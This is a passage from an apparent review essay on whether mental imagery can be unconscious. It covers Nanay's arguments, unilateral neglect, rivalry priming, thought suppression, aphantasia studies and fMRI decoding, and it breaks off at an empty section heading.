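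### Experiments that do not ask about experience

Nanay's second argument is that most experiments on imagery, including the most famous ones, don't take people's experience into account. His example is mental rotation, where psychologists infer imagery from response times. Those times would be the same whether or not anybody experienced anything turning. He concludes that the concept of imagery in these experiments "should not (and cannot) have consciousness as a built-in feature".

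This is only partly right as history. Shepard and Metzler noted what their subjects said they imagined, and Kosslyn and colleagues excluded some people based on what those people reported. But neither team used ratings of experience to calculate speeds.

The conclusion doesn't follow in any case. A spectator is by definition someone who watches, yet a turnstile counts the spectators at a football match without detecting whether anyone watches the game. This shows only that the turnstile may count some people who aren't spectators. Similarly, response times may reflect a process that is accompanied by imagery experience in some people but not in others. Someone who defines imagery as an experience can then say that the second group did the task without imagery. In 2012 the philosopher Liz Irvine made a related suggestion to Phillips, that if reports and performance don't correlate, perhaps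 researchers shouldn't treat them as measures of the same thing. Phillips was reluctant to accept this, because people who have imagery typically say that they used it to solve the task.

The argument does establish the more modest point that a scientist can study the process that produces the rising times without first settling who experiences what.

### One category for many phenomena

His third argument is that a wide category of imagery lets one theory explain many findings that would otherwise need separate explanations. He includes dreams, memories of past episodes, many hallucinations, some expectations about what one is about to see, and two parts of ordinary vision, filling in at the blind spot and *amodal completion*. The blind spot is the small region of each eye where the optic nerve leaves it, which has no light receptors. If you close one eye and look at patterned wallpaper,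 you still don't see a hole. In amodal completion, the visual system represents the hidden parts of things. When a cat sits behind a picket fence, you take it to be one whole cat rather than several separate pieces.

If amodal completion counts as imagery, it is easy to argue that imagery can be unconscious. Phillips asked Nanay whether he had made this argument in an earlier paper: we use mental imagery to represent the hidden parts of objects, and we often represent those parts unconsciously, so mental imagery is often unconscious. The conclusion follows, but a critic of the wide category will deny the first premise. She can agree that the visual system does something about the middle of the cat but see no reason to call it imagery.

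Whether the category unifies anything depends on what its members have in common. This definition covers both amodal completion and visualising, but it describes them by what does *not* trigger them and doesn't yet explain either. A theory that explained both by the same mechanism would be a gain. Aphantasia offers a rough test, because if people used one mechanism for both, those who can't visualise should also have trouble completing hidden shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some do and others don't, which leaves the matter open.

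The category is also so broad that it is less useful for answering the question about the windows. If filling in the blind spot is enough, then practically everyone with aphantasia has imagery whenever they close one eye and look at a wall. We still wouldn't know whether the flatmate counts his windows with an image or from plain knowledge.

Nanay's definition may also be too narrow. For vision, his "early sensory cortices" are V1 and a few other areas, and it isn't certain that everyone who visualises something uses them. Pearson and colleagues counted at least 20 studies between 1993 and 2010 that compared activity in early visual areas during imagery with activity during perception or rest. Many found no significant activity above baseline during imagery, though slightly more did. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) describes a newer study that links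 imagery more closely to higher-level systems, which interpret sensory information. If someone vividly pictured an apple using only those higher-level systems, she would not have mental imagery by the 2020 definition.

| | Imagery as an experience | Imagery as early sensory processing that input does not trigger directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Picturing an apple and seeing it in the mind's eye, with the early visual cortex taking part** | Yes | Yes |
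| **Picturing an apple in the same way, without the early visual cortex (if this ever happens)** | Yes | No |
| **Counting windows with a layout in the early visual cortex that one does not experience** | No | Yes |
| **Early visual processing of the hidden middle of a cat, with no experience of that part** | No | Yes |

The definition in Nanay's 2024 book, as quoted by a commentator on The Brains Blog, avoids the problem in the second row. Like the encyclopedia's definition, it refers to perceptual representation and doesn't mention any part of the brain. Because it requires a representation, stray activity in the visual cortex would not count as imagery. But the definition's width now depends on which representations count as perceptual, so the difficulty about width remains.

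### The neglected half of an imagined scene

Nanay rests most of his case on evidence, adapting well-known arguments for unconscious perception to imagery. He considers an argument from visual agnosia but drops it. People with this condition can often handle objects that they can't identify, which many have taken as a sign of unconscious perception, so one might expect their imagery to be unconscious too. But two such patients, D.F. and C.K., could inspect and manipulate their visual images, and Nanay accepts that their imagery was not unconscious.

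He puts more weight on *unilateral neglect*, a common result of a stroke, in which people lose awareness of one side of what is in front of them. A patient who neglects the left may eat only from the right half of her plate and bump into things on her left. If she has to cross out all the lines on a sheet of paper, she crosses out only the ones on the right, but if she has to rub them out, she eventually gets to the ones on the left too. This suggests that her eyes and visual cortex are working and that she can't free her attention from whatever remains on the right.

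Some patients also neglect one side of what they imagine. French patients who visualised the map of France reported hardly anything on one side of it, and other patients did something similar with the stars. Nanay argues that these patients have an image of the missing side but don't experience it. His evidence is that the part of the visual cortex that deals with the neglected side "is activated during the exercise of mental imagery", much as the healthy side is when someone looks at the same thing.

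For this he cites Rees and colleagues (2000), who scanned one man with damage to the right parietal lobe while they showed him photographs of faces and houses on the left, on the right or on both sides. He pressed buttons to say where he had seen something. When there was a picture on each side, he usually saw only the one on the right, yet his right visual cortex, which processes the left side of the visual field, responded to the picture he had missed. This is good evidence that the visual cortex can respond to a picture that someone doesn't report seeing. But the picture was in front of his eyes, so the activity was perception rather than imagery by any definition, including Nanay's.

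A scan of a patient with neglect looking at photographs is a poor guide to what happens when another patient imagines a map, because neglect in perception and neglect in imagery can occur separately. Nanay himself reports that some people neglect one side of what they see but not of what they imagine, and that others do the reverse. The visual cortex of patients with neglect is largely undamaged, so it may also become active on the neglected side when they imagine.

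Another, simpler explanation of the missing half of France is that the patient never forms an image of it. If people need attention to build up an image part by part, someone who can't direct attention to the left will build only the right. Nanay also cites evidence that when neglect patients dream, their eyes don't move toward the neglected side, but this fits both explanations equally well. To decide between them, researchers would have to scan patients while they visualise the map and look for a pattern that corresponds to the missing half.

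### Told not to imagine a red apple

The other case involves healthy people and *binocular rivalry*. If your left eye sees red stripes and your right eye sees green ones, you mostly see one set for a while and then the other, rather than a mixture. What you saw just before affects which colour you see. Pace and colleagues (2023), in *Different mechanisms for supporting mental imagery and perceptual representations*, explain that a weak stimulus makes you more likely to see the same pattern again, while a strong one makes you less likely to, because the neurons that respond to it start to tire.

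Imagining a pattern acts like a weak stimulus, an effect called rivalry priming. The longer people imagine one of the two patterns, the more likely they are to see it when each eye is shown a different one. According to Pearson and colleagues, merely paying attention to a pattern doesn't produce the same increase with time, and a bright, uniform background interferes with forming images. The method is attractive because people only have to say which colour they see, without describing an image.

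Kwok, Leys and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Thought-Control Failure*, used rivalry priming to study what happens when people try not to think of something. They ran five experiments with 67 people in total. In the main one, ten participants did more than 100 trials each, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Controlling Our Thoughts Is Harder Than It Seems*. On each trial, participants read a cue, such as "red apple" or "green broccoli", and spent seven seconds either imagining the thing or trying not to. If they were trying not to imagine it and it came to mind anyway, they pressed a button. They then saw a red pattern with one eye and a green one with the other, and said which colour was dominant.

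When participants had tried not to imagine a red apple, red still dominated more often than chance would predict, even when they had not pressed the button. Nanay reports that the effect was as large as when they imagined the apple on purpose. UNSW's *Don't even think about it* (2019) quotes Joel Pearson, who directs the laboratory, as concluding that there was a representation of the apple "most probably in the visual cortex". Nanay goes further than the team's own paper by calling this representation unconscious mental imagery.

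However, everyone in the experiment had just read the word "red", and the word alone might have made them more likely to see red or to say that they did. To control for this, the researchers filled the seven seconds with a bright yellow display in one condition, and the effect disappeared. Nanay argues that a bright light should interfere with a visual representation but not with a verbal one. Pearson and colleagues provide some independent support for this. They report that background light disturbed people with strong imagery in a visual memory task but not in a verbal one.

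Another of the experiments makes the light control harder to interpret. When participants thought about something else, such as a white cloud, the effect also disappeared, even without the bright light. The light may have worked the same way, by distracting people from the apple. A later rivalry experiment, *Neurodiversity in mental simulation* (2025), which used eye movements to tell what people were seeing, found priming from concepts but none from visual imagery. If that is right, thinking of red things may be enough to shift rivalry without any mental picture. The light control makes a sensory explanation the more likely one here, but doesn't prove it.

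The priming effect also varies more between people than the averages suggest. *Between-subject variability in the influence of mental imagery on conscious perception* (2019) reproduced the effect for a group. When the researchers modelled each person separately, however, some people were more likely to see what they had just imagined, almost as many were less likely to, and many others showed no effect. This makes it unsafe to infer from one person's rivalry results whether that person has formed an image.

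It is harder still to show that Kwok and colleagues' participants didn't experience the apple. People who didn't press the button reported no red imagery, but this doesn't establish Nanay's claim that they "had no awareness of any red mental imagery". Pressing the button meant admitting failure at the task, and someone who had a faint tinge of red for half a second might not think it worth reporting, or might not count it as imagining an apple. An unpressed button shows only that a representation went unreported, not that it was "nonreportable", the word the team uses in its abstract.

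Some arithmetic shows how far unreported flashes could go towards explaining the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that imagining a red apple on purpose raises red's share of wins from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that people who try not to imagine it have an unreported flash on a quarter of the trials, and that a flash works as well as deliberate imagining. Red would then win on

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 50% = 52.5%

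of those trials. If the effect really is as large as in deliberate imagining, occasional flashes can't explain it, and people would need to have unreported imagery on nearly every trial. That is a point in Nanay's favour. But an experiment with ten people can easily fail to find a difference between two effects that are not in fact equal.

Pearson's group later looked for the suppressed apple in the brain. Medical Xpress (2020) describes an experiment in which 15 people tried for 12 seconds not to think of green broccoli or a red apple, and were not allowed to think of something else instead. The researchers found a visual representation of the object even when participants believed they had kept it out of their minds. This makes it more likely that the trace is visual, but the claim that it was unconscious still depends on what the participants believed. In *Decoding the contents and strength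 of imagery before volitional engagement*, Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019) found information in the visual cortex that preceded and influenced what people then chose to imagine. They left to future research whether such representations are "genuinely non-conscious or not".

### Genuinely imagery and genuinely unconscious

In *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, McKilliam and Kirberg (2025) argue that anyone who claims to have found unconscious imagery must show that the state is unconscious, and not just unreported because of response bias. Anyone making the claim must also say how image-like perceptual processing has to be, and how indirectly it has to be triggered, to count as imagery. McKilliam and Kirberg think the existing evidence is less compelling than it looks.

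The first part is harder to meet for imagery than for perception. People can be reluctant to say that they saw a masked picture, so an experimenter can make them guess whether it showed a face or a house. If they do no better than chance, they probably saw nothing useful. This does not work with the red apple, because everyone has read the cue and can answer "red" without any image. The experimenter could ask about something the cue left open, such as which way the stalk was pointing, but then there is no right answer to check against. It would be better to ask for finer ratings than a single button allows and look only at trials on which people report no trace of colour, but this still relies on their own judgement of what they experienced.

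On the second part, Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, raises a worry about format. Theorists use unconscious imagery to explain how people who don't experience imagery manage tasks such as mental rotation, and the usual explanation of performance on those tasks relies on the format of the images. If the unconscious states had a different format from both conscious imagery and perception, they could not explain performance in that way, and Blomkvist doubts that they should then count as imagery.

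An example of unconscious imagery needs a single state that is both imagery and unexperienced. A man who fails to notice a photograph on his left has an unexperienced state, but it isn't imagery. A woman who describes only half of France may have no image of the other half. So even together, the two cases don't show that anyone has an image without experiencing it.

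## What people without imagery experience can and cannot do

If anyone has images without experiencing them, people with aphantasia are the most likely candidates, since many of them do well on tasks that other people say they do by visualising. Researchers have also looked for side effects of visualising that are hard to fake, such as a change in pupil size, but most of these are missing in people with aphantasia.

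### Normal scores on imagery tasks

*Visual working memory performance in aphantasia* (Jacobs, Schwarzkopf and Silvanto, 2018) describes an early experiment with one woman who had lifelong aphantasia. She was asked to judge whether a dot fell inside the outline of a shape she had seen earlier. She did as well as people with imagery, though she was a poor judge of how well she was doing. On a test of visual working memory, the ability to hold in mind for a few seconds what one has just seen, she did worse than people with imagery on the trials that required the most precision. Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025), in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, suggest that she may have done the easier trials in some non-visual way that was too coarse for the harder ones.

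Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery*, compared 20 people who had lifelong aphantasia to 20 people of similar age and IQ with typical imagery. In a test of spatial span, participants watched boxes on a screen change colour one after another, then tapped them in the same order. In a planning task, they looked at coloured balls hanging in stockings and worked out in their heads the fewest moves needed to produce a different arrangement. They also did a version of Shepard and Metzler's rotation task.

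According to Phillips, the aphantasia group was about as accurate as the other group on all three tasks, though somewhat slower at planning as the problems got harder. In the rotation task, both groups' accuracy and response times changed with the angle in the same way. The rise in response times is more informative than the correct answers, because people who only compared routes through the cubes would not show that rise. When Pounder and colleagues looked only at people with the lowest possible VVIQ score, they again found no significant differences in general, although these people were slower at rotation.

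Other tests have had similar results. Liu and Bartolomeo (2023) asked people to imagine pairs of things and compare them, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Purkart and colleagues report that people with aphantasia were as accurate as the others in this study, but slower and less confident. Speed and colleagues add that people with aphantasia were not slower on questions about spatial layout. In *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes*, Milton, Fulford and colleagues (2021) found that 24 people with aphantasia did as well as 20 people with average imagery on standard memory tests, though not at remembering their own past. In *No clear evidence of a difference*, Pounder, Eardley and colleagues (2024) found that people who say they cannot imagine sounds did about as well as everyone else on auditory imagery tasks.

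### Right answers without images

To treat a correct answer as evidence of an image, one has to assume that only an image could have produced it. Park (2019), in *Why Successful Performance in Imagery Tasks Does Not Require the Manipulation of Mental Imagery*, finds this assumption in an argument of Nanay's, which he sets out as follows:

1. Doing well on imagery tasks requires manipulating mental imagery.
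2. People with aphantasia have no conscious mental images.
3. People with aphantasia do well on imagery tasks.
4. So people with aphantasia use unconscious mental images.

Park rejects the first step of the argument, because someone comparing two solids made of cubes could pick out a striking feature of one, such as a short, bent arm, look for the same feature in the other, and check how it joins the rest. If this method works, a right answer isn't evidence that the person used an image. Pylyshyn had suggested that people with ordinary imagery also do something like this.

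Park cites the 2010 study of MX, the retired building inspector who lost his imagery, as evidence that somebody has actually used another method. MX did the rotation task well, but his response times did not rise in a straight line with the angle. Park infers that he used a different strategy from the control group. This is weak evidence, since the control group's times also departed from a straight line, at 100° and 180°, and one man's times are likely to be more irregular than a group average.

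Park has better evidence from a memory task devised by the psychologist Lee Brooks. People listen to instructions for filling in a grid, such as "In the next square to the right put a D", and then write the letters in the correct squares of a blank grid. A second version replaces the directions with words like "good" and "quick", so people have no layout to picture and must remember the words. Highly educated healthy people usually remember 8 to 10 items with the grid and 5 to 7 without it. MX remembered an average of 4.33 with the grid and 6.33 without it, so the layout that helps other people did not help him.

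Four weeks later, MX did the grid task again and his score rose to 6.8. It fell to 4.7 when he had to keep saying "the" while he listened, but was 6.9 when he had to tap out a figure of eight instead. Repeating a word interferes with rehearsing words, and tapping a pattern interferes with remembering locations. Most people's scores on the grid task suffer from the tapping rather than the talking. MX's score fell only with the talking, so he was almost certainly remembering the instructions as words.

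There is also evidence that people with lifelong aphantasia use other strategies. Keogh and colleagues (2021) asked people to remember the tilt of a Gabor patch, a small disc of blurred light and dark stripes. Phillips reports that those with aphantasia did as well overall as the other participants, but were less likely to agree that they had tried to imagine the patterns until the test. They also did not show the *oblique effect*, the usual tendency to distinguish and remember horizontal and vertical lines better than slanted ones. Phillips takes this to suggest that they used a label, such as "two o'clock" or "60 degrees".

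The missing oblique effect is less clear evidence than the strategy ratings that the aphantasia group used words. People who relied on words might be expected to do especially well with vertical and horizontal stripes, because "vertical" is a quicker and more exact label than "a little past two o'clock". The result still suggests that the two groups remembered the tilt in different ways.

Speed and colleagues mention a study in which people with aphantasia did better than controls at mental rotation. They more often said they had used an analytic strategy, such as logic and rules, and less often said they had imagined the objects or their own bodies turning. Together with the slower times that Pounder and colleagues found among the lowest scorers, this could mean that many people with aphantasia compare the objects piece by piece. However, a person may also answer slowly because she is being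 careful or because she is mentally turning something more slowly. And if she had an image that she didn't experience, she would not report using it. She might notice only the reasoning that accompanied it and sincerely call her strategy analytic.

Park is right that normal scores alone do not show that anyone has unconscious images. But his objection is strongest where there is evidence of another method, as there is for MX, who used words for the grid. That does not tell us how MX did other tasks.

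### Tasks that leave little room for words

In Keogh and colleagues' memory task, the patches stayed on the screen for a second or more, long enough for participants to think of a label. Knight, Milton and Zeman (2022), in *Memory without Imagery*, tried to prevent labelling by showing people a randomly tilted patch for only a quarter of a second, then covering it with a mask so that no trace lingered in vision. Participants reported the tilt nine seconds later. On half the trials, they also had to take in a sequence of dots in a grid before answering. Everyone in the aphantasia group had a VVIQ score of 16.

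The team found no significant differences between the participants with aphantasia and the controls in any condition. They had not expected this, and wrote that it was "unclear how" people with aphantasia did the task. According to Phillips, a second group got the same behavioural result with a very similar task. *Aphantasia and visual working memory* (Knight, Milton and Zeman, 2026) also reports no direct evidence of impairment.

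The design makes labelling difficult but perhaps not impossible. Someone could take in the tilt in a quarter of a second and put it into words during the delay, but they would have to hold it in some other form until they found the words. Labels are also coarse. The hours on a clock face are 30° apart, so someone who remembered only the nearest hour would be off by up to 15°, and by 7.5° on average. Finer labels would take longer to find.

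Phillips points out in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* that people could also do tasks of this kind with abstract spatial or sensorimotor strategies, which require neither words nor a visual image. You might remember the tilt as a direction in space, without any stripes, or as the angle at which you would hold your hand. So Knight and colleagues' results make it unlikely that people with aphantasia do everything with words, but they don't show that the remembered tilt is visual.

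The other result that is hard to explain by a verbal strategy also comes from MX. Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia*, recorded electrical activity from his scalp while he did a letter rotation task. When people mentally rotate something, the voltage over the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, becomes more negative and varies with the angle of rotation. MX was as accurate as the controls, and his response times followed the same pattern. With normal letters, his electrical signal also changed with the angle much as theirs did.

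MX was still more than 90% accurate with mirror-reversed letters, but the signal did not vary with the angle. Zhao and colleagues infer that he used another strategy for these letters. Phillips suggests instead that MX may have rotated these harder letters too, but started at more variable times, so the signal disappeared when the researchers averaged the trials. On either explanation, he seems to have rotated the normal letters much as other people do.

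This is some of the best evidence that a person who reports no image can still use the kind of process imagery tasks measure. But the signal comes from a region that processes spatial information, and it does not show that MX had anything like a picture of the letter. Zhao and colleagues conclude that someone who cannot create a "depictive representation" may still be able to carry out spatial transformations. MX also had imagery for most of his life before he lost it, so he may have kept a skill that people with lifelong aphantasia never acquired.

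### Imagined patterns and imagined light

If people with aphantasia had ordinary visual images but failed to experience them, those images should affect vision in the usual ways. One such effect is *rivalry priming*, in which people who imagine a red pattern are more likely to see red when each eye is then shown a different pattern. Keogh and Pearson (2018) tested this in 15 people who identified as having aphantasia. Cued by the letter R or G, participants tried to imagine a red patch with horizontal stripes or a green one with vertical stripes, rated how vivid it was, and then said which colour they saw first. What they had tried to imagine did not affect which colour they saw first, although it did for the controls.

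*Revisiting the blind mind* (Keogh and Pearson, 2024) reports the same result in more than fifty participants with aphantasia. Speed and colleagues report that 88% of people with a VVIQ score below 32 showed no priming, so about one in eight did. A smaller independent test in *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* (Monzel, Agren and colleagues, 2025) found less priming in 30 people with aphantasia than in people with imagery, but the statistical evidence for a difference was modest. Many people with imagery don't show the effect either, so the difference between the groups is more informative than any one person's result.

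Purkart and colleagues raise the objection that the participants may not have tried very hard. The participants knew they had aphantasia, and the researchers asked them to do something they believed they could not do.

Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, measured pupil size, which people cannot easily control. Pupils shrink in bright light, and people with imagery also have smaller pupils when they imagine something bright than when they imagine something dark. On each trial, participants looked for five seconds at one or four triangles, which were white, light grey, dark grey or black. After eight seconds of black screen, which gave any after-image time to fade, they looked at a plain grey screen and imagined the triangles.

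The 42 people in the comparison group had wider pupils when they imagined dark triangles than when they imagined bright ones, and the difference was greater on trials where they rated their image as more vivid. In the 18 people with aphantasia, brightness affected the pupils as usual when they looked at the triangles but had no significant effect when they tried to imagine them. With a single triangle to imagine, 11 of the 18 did not have wider pupils for dark than for bright, compared with 4 of the 42.

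The experiment also checked whether people were trying. Pupils widen with mental effort, and in both groups they were wider when people tried to imagine four triangles rather than one. The aphantasia group was therefore probably trying, though the team did not ask anyone afterwards what they had been supposed to imagine and could not completely rule out a lack of engagement.

Kay and colleagues noted that a pupil response in people who report no image could be a sign of imagery below awareness. They found no such sign, but with 18 participants the evidence against one is not overwhelming. By their calculation, the aphantasia group's results were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The group was also older than the comparison group of students, with an average age of about 36 compared with about 20. Pupils become less responsive with age, but the two groups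 responded similarly to real brightness, and the difference in their pupil responses during imagery remained when the researchers took age into account.

Phillips describes two experiments on visual search that fit these results. Imagining an object usually helps people find a picture of it, but it helped people with aphantasia less. They were also slower to find hidden objects in crowded scenes like those in the *Where's Wally?* books. If they have unconscious images of what they are looking for, those images are less useful in search than other people's.

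### Frightening stories and remembered shocks

People sweat slightly when they are frightened, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. In *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021) measured skin conductance while people read frightening stories. According to the trade publication mivision, 22 of the 46 participants had aphantasia. Skin conductance rose in those with imagery but stayed essentially flat in those with aphantasia. The aphantasia group did react to frightening pictures, and Wicken and colleagues concluded that the missing reaction to stories probably came from their inability to visualise rather than from a general lack of emotion.

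The objection about effort is weaker here because images usually come without effort when people read. Phillips also notes that the researchers had participants summarise the stories and excluded trials where they could not. The people with aphantasia had understood the frightening parts but did not sweat in response to them.

Monzel and colleagues, however, found skin responses in people with aphantasia when they only thought about something frightening. Participants first learned that one of two pictures, a Christmas bauble or a banana box, came with an electric shock. They then heard descriptions of the two objects and had to imagine each ten times, with no shocks. Thirty of the 105 participants had aphantasia, 44 had imagery and kept their eyes closed, and 31 had imagery but stared at a bright white screen meant to interfere with their images.

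The people with aphantasia had a measurable skin response to an average of 6.68 of the ten requests to imagine the object that had come with a shock, compared with 5.90 for the harmless object. Many of these responses were therefore not due to fear. But at the start they responded clearly more strongly to the feared object than to the harmless one, and this difference faded over the session, as it did in the other groups. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups. They had planned to exclude people who had not learned the fear well enough, but dropped that rule because it would have removed too many participants. A separate analysis that applied the rule gave similar results for the main comparison.

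The obvious explanation is that thinking "that's the one with the shock" is enough to make people sweat. If so, a skin response doesn't prove that someone formed an unconscious image, and the lack of a response during a story is harder to interpret. A shock you felt an hour ago is more alarming than a shark in a story, whether or not you can picture either. Speed and colleagues mention earlier work in which people with aphantasia felt less absorbed in a short story than other people did. Wicken's participants may have sweated less because the stories absorbed them less, and a lack of images could be why. In that case, their flat skin response is only indirect evidence about whether they formed an image.

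### When nobody asks for an image

Most of these experiments rely on instructions to imagine something, which is a poor way to detect images that people don't know they have. Purkart and colleagues designed a priming task that never mentions images. In the first part, participants saw a red patch with horizontal stripes and a blue patch with vertical stripes, 50 times each, and pressed a key to report the colour. In the second part, a plain red or blue circle appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a striped patch, and participants had to report as quickly as possible whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. If a red circle automatically calls up an image of the red patch, people should respond faster when the stripes that follow are horizontal and slower when they are vertical.

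The team tested 151 people online. The 62 with typical imagery answered about 30 milliseconds faster when the circle matched the stripes. For the 89 with aphantasia, the difference was 2 milliseconds, which is not reliably different from zero. When the researchers showed a letter instead of a circle and gave people three seconds to form an image deliberately, the difference was 30 milliseconds for people with typical imagery and 5 for those with aphantasia. The 46 people with the lowest possible VVIQ score showed no reliable priming in either version. For another 37 people, who scored between 17 and 32, the version without instructions gave an inconclusive result.

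Purkart and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia have trouble forming images, whether conscious or unconscious. Their result is stronger evidence than the rivalry results, because participants had no reason to hold back when nobody had asked them to visualise. The conclusion still depends on the assumption that the 30-millisecond speed-up comes from an image. Half the test patches were black and white, so the speed-up can't just come from seeing the same colour twice. But people may have learned to associate red with horizontal, which could make them faster without an image.

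One would then have to explain why people with aphantasia did not learn the same association. A possible reason is that the first part of the task asked only about colour. Anyone who ignored the direction of the stripes would not have learned to associate it with the circle, and people who don't visualise may be less inclined to notice such details when they don't need them. It is also puzzling that the amount of priming a person showed without instructions was unrelated to the amount they showed when trying to form an image, if both depend on the same ability.

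A case study by Duan and colleagues, which Speed and colleagues describe, had a different result. One person with aphantasia heard a high or low tone, then saw two striped patches and had to say which way the second was turned relative to the first. The person had learned without instruction that the tone indicated the second patch's tilt, and did no worse than controls. When told to imagine the second patch, the person did as well as controls after half a second but worse after six seconds. This could mean that only involuntary imagery was intact, but the study tested one person, while Purkart and colleagues tested 89.

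Reading is another way to look for imagery that people haven't been asked to form. Some psychologists think that understanding a word involves *mental simulation*, a partial and usually unconscious reactivation of the processes involved in seeing, hearing or handling the thing. If so, reading the word "zebra" briefly activates some of the same processes as seeing a zebra.

Speed and colleagues asked 30 people with aphantasia and 29 controls whether one thing is a physical part of another, as a nose is part of a face. For some participants, all the false pairs were unrelated, such as apple and cloud, so they could say "yes" whenever the two words seemed to go together. Others got related false pairs, such as donkey and mule, so they had to think about the things themselves. Correct "yes" answers took an average of 956 milliseconds when the false pairs were related, compared with 819 when they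 were unrelated. People with aphantasia were no slower than controls.

When word association did not help, response times in both groups depended partly on other people's perceptual ratings, and mostly on whether the part had appeared in those people's first mental image of the object. Speed and colleagues take this as evidence that people with aphantasia simulate what things look like. But the ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in response times in either group, and each combination of group and type of pair had only about 15 people. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect an unmeasured property of the words.

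Muraki and Pexman, in *Simulation in the 'Blind' mind*, used a larger sample of 104 people with aphantasia and 104 controls matched for age, gender and education. Both groups responded faster to words for things that people have more sensory and bodily experience of, which makes it more likely that the effect is real. It is less clear whether the effect comes from an imagistic representation, because what people know about a thing can also make the word for it easy to process. Speed and colleagues also report an experiment in which people with aphantasia did not show the usual muscular signs of simulation while reading sentences about hand movements, so some forms of simulation may not be intact.

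### Dreams and flashes

Many people with aphantasia sometimes experience images, particularly in dreams. Phillips cites surveys in which they report fewer dreams than other people and describe their dreams more abstractly, though with no less spatial complexity. Among people with a VVIQ score of 16, about 30% said they had occasional brief flashes of imagery, and nearly 10% were not sure. Most of those who scored between 17 and 23 had flashes.

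These flashes make it harder to show that any image such a person uses is unconscious. If a person has a brief flash while mentally rotating a figure and the researcher asks only about the person's usual imagery, the researcher will not learn of the flash. Such flashes are less likely to explain the results of Knight and colleagues, whose participants had to remember a new tilt on each trial.

### The combined pattern

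A theory of aphantasia has to explain why people with aphantasia do well on many imagery tasks and why the usual effects of visualising are missing. If they have ordinary images that they don't experience, we would expect their pupils to respond to imagined light, but they don't. If they have no images of any kind, something else has to explain MX's brain signal and how people remember a masked tilt. These results come from different groups, with VVIQ cut-offs between 16 and 32, so one person with aphantasia may not show all of them.

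| What researchers measured | Result in aphantasia | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial span, planning and rotation (Pounder and colleagues) | Normal accuracy, sometimes slower | People can use other strategies |
| Memory for a briefly shown, masked tilt (Knight and colleagues) | Normal | People may remember a direction without an image of stripes |
| Electrical signal of rotation in MX (Zhao and colleagues) | Present for normal letters, absent for reversed ones | One man, who used to have imagery |
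| Skin response to the thought of an object that came with a shock (Monzel and colleagues) | Present | Knowing about the shock may be enough |
| Effects of sensory experience on word processing (Speed and colleagues; Muraki and Pexman) | Present | Other knowledge about the words may explain them |
| Better memory for vertical and horizontal stripes (Keogh and colleagues) | Missing | It is unclear which strategy would remove the effect |
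| Rivalry priming (Keogh and Pearson) | Missing in most people | Many people with imagery don't show it either |
| Pupil response to imagined brightness (Kay and colleagues) | Missing | Only 18 people with aphantasia |
| Skin response to frightening stories (Wicken and colleagues) | Missing | The stories may have been less absorbing for them |
| Priming without instructions to imagine (Purkart and colleagues) | Missing | The priming may not come from an image |

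## What brain activity shows about unexperienced imagery

Pupil responses and priming are side effects of forming an image, and most people with aphantasia don't show them. Brain scans are a more direct way to look for the image itself. Early studies, such as those of MX, only compared how strongly whole regions responded. Most newer studies use *decoding*, or predicting from patterns of brain activity what a person is seeing, remembering or trying to imagine. Several teams have decoded such content in people who say they experience no image, but these results are easy to overinterpret.

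### Decoding and cross-decoding

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells by several seconds. It measures them in small cubes of tissue, often about 2 mm across. Suppose that the visual cortex had only four such cubes, A to D, and that the two flatmates who counted their windows now lie in the scanner. They look at vertical or horizontal stripes, and later they try to imagine them. These are invented averages over many trials:

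| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Either flatmate sees vertical stripes** | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Either flatmate sees horizontal stripes** | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| **She imagines vertical stripes** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **She imagines horizontal stripes** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| **He tries to imagine vertical stripes** | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| **He tries to imagine horizontal stripes** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

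Every row adds up to 20, so someone who compared only the total activity would find no difference. A simple way to decode what he is trying to imagine is as follows:

1. Record many trials, telling him each time which stripes to imagine.
2. Set some of the trials aside and average the rest, separately for vertical and horizontal stripes.
3. Compare each trial you set aside with the two averages and choose the closer one.
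4. Count how often this choice is right. Guessing would be right half the time.

Suppose one of the trials you set aside has the values 5, 5, 6, 4. Its squared differences from his average for vertical stripes add up to 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and those from his average for horizontal stripes add up to 0 + 0 + 9 + 9 = 18. The decoder therefore classifies the trial as vertical.

In *cross-decoding*, the averages come from one condition and the trials from another. If you compare the same trial with the averages for *seeing* stripes, the sum is 34 for both vertical and horizontal, so the decoder can only guess. A trial on which she imagines vertical stripes might read 6, 5, 5, 4. Its sum is 26 for seeing vertical stripes and 42 for seeing horizontal ones, so a decoder trained on seeing gets it right. When she imagines stripes, her visual cortex responds as it does when she sees them, but more weakly,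 whereas his responds differently.

Successful decoding shows that the visual cortex contains information about the stripes, and successful cross-decoding shows that imagining and seeing share at least part of a code. Neither result shows that the rest of the brain uses this information, though if people did a task better when their visual cortex contained more of it, that would be some evidence that it does. A decoder also picks up anything else that differs between the conditions, including where people direct their attention or their eyes.

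Some decoders produce a picture of what the person saw or imagined. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, warn that the software drawing these pictures has learned what pictures usually look like, so it can draw a realistic one from a signal containing very little information. Researchers have even obtained convincing pictures from randomised brain data by generating many and keeping the best. A lifelike reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the person had a lifelike mental image.

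### Holding a tilt in memory

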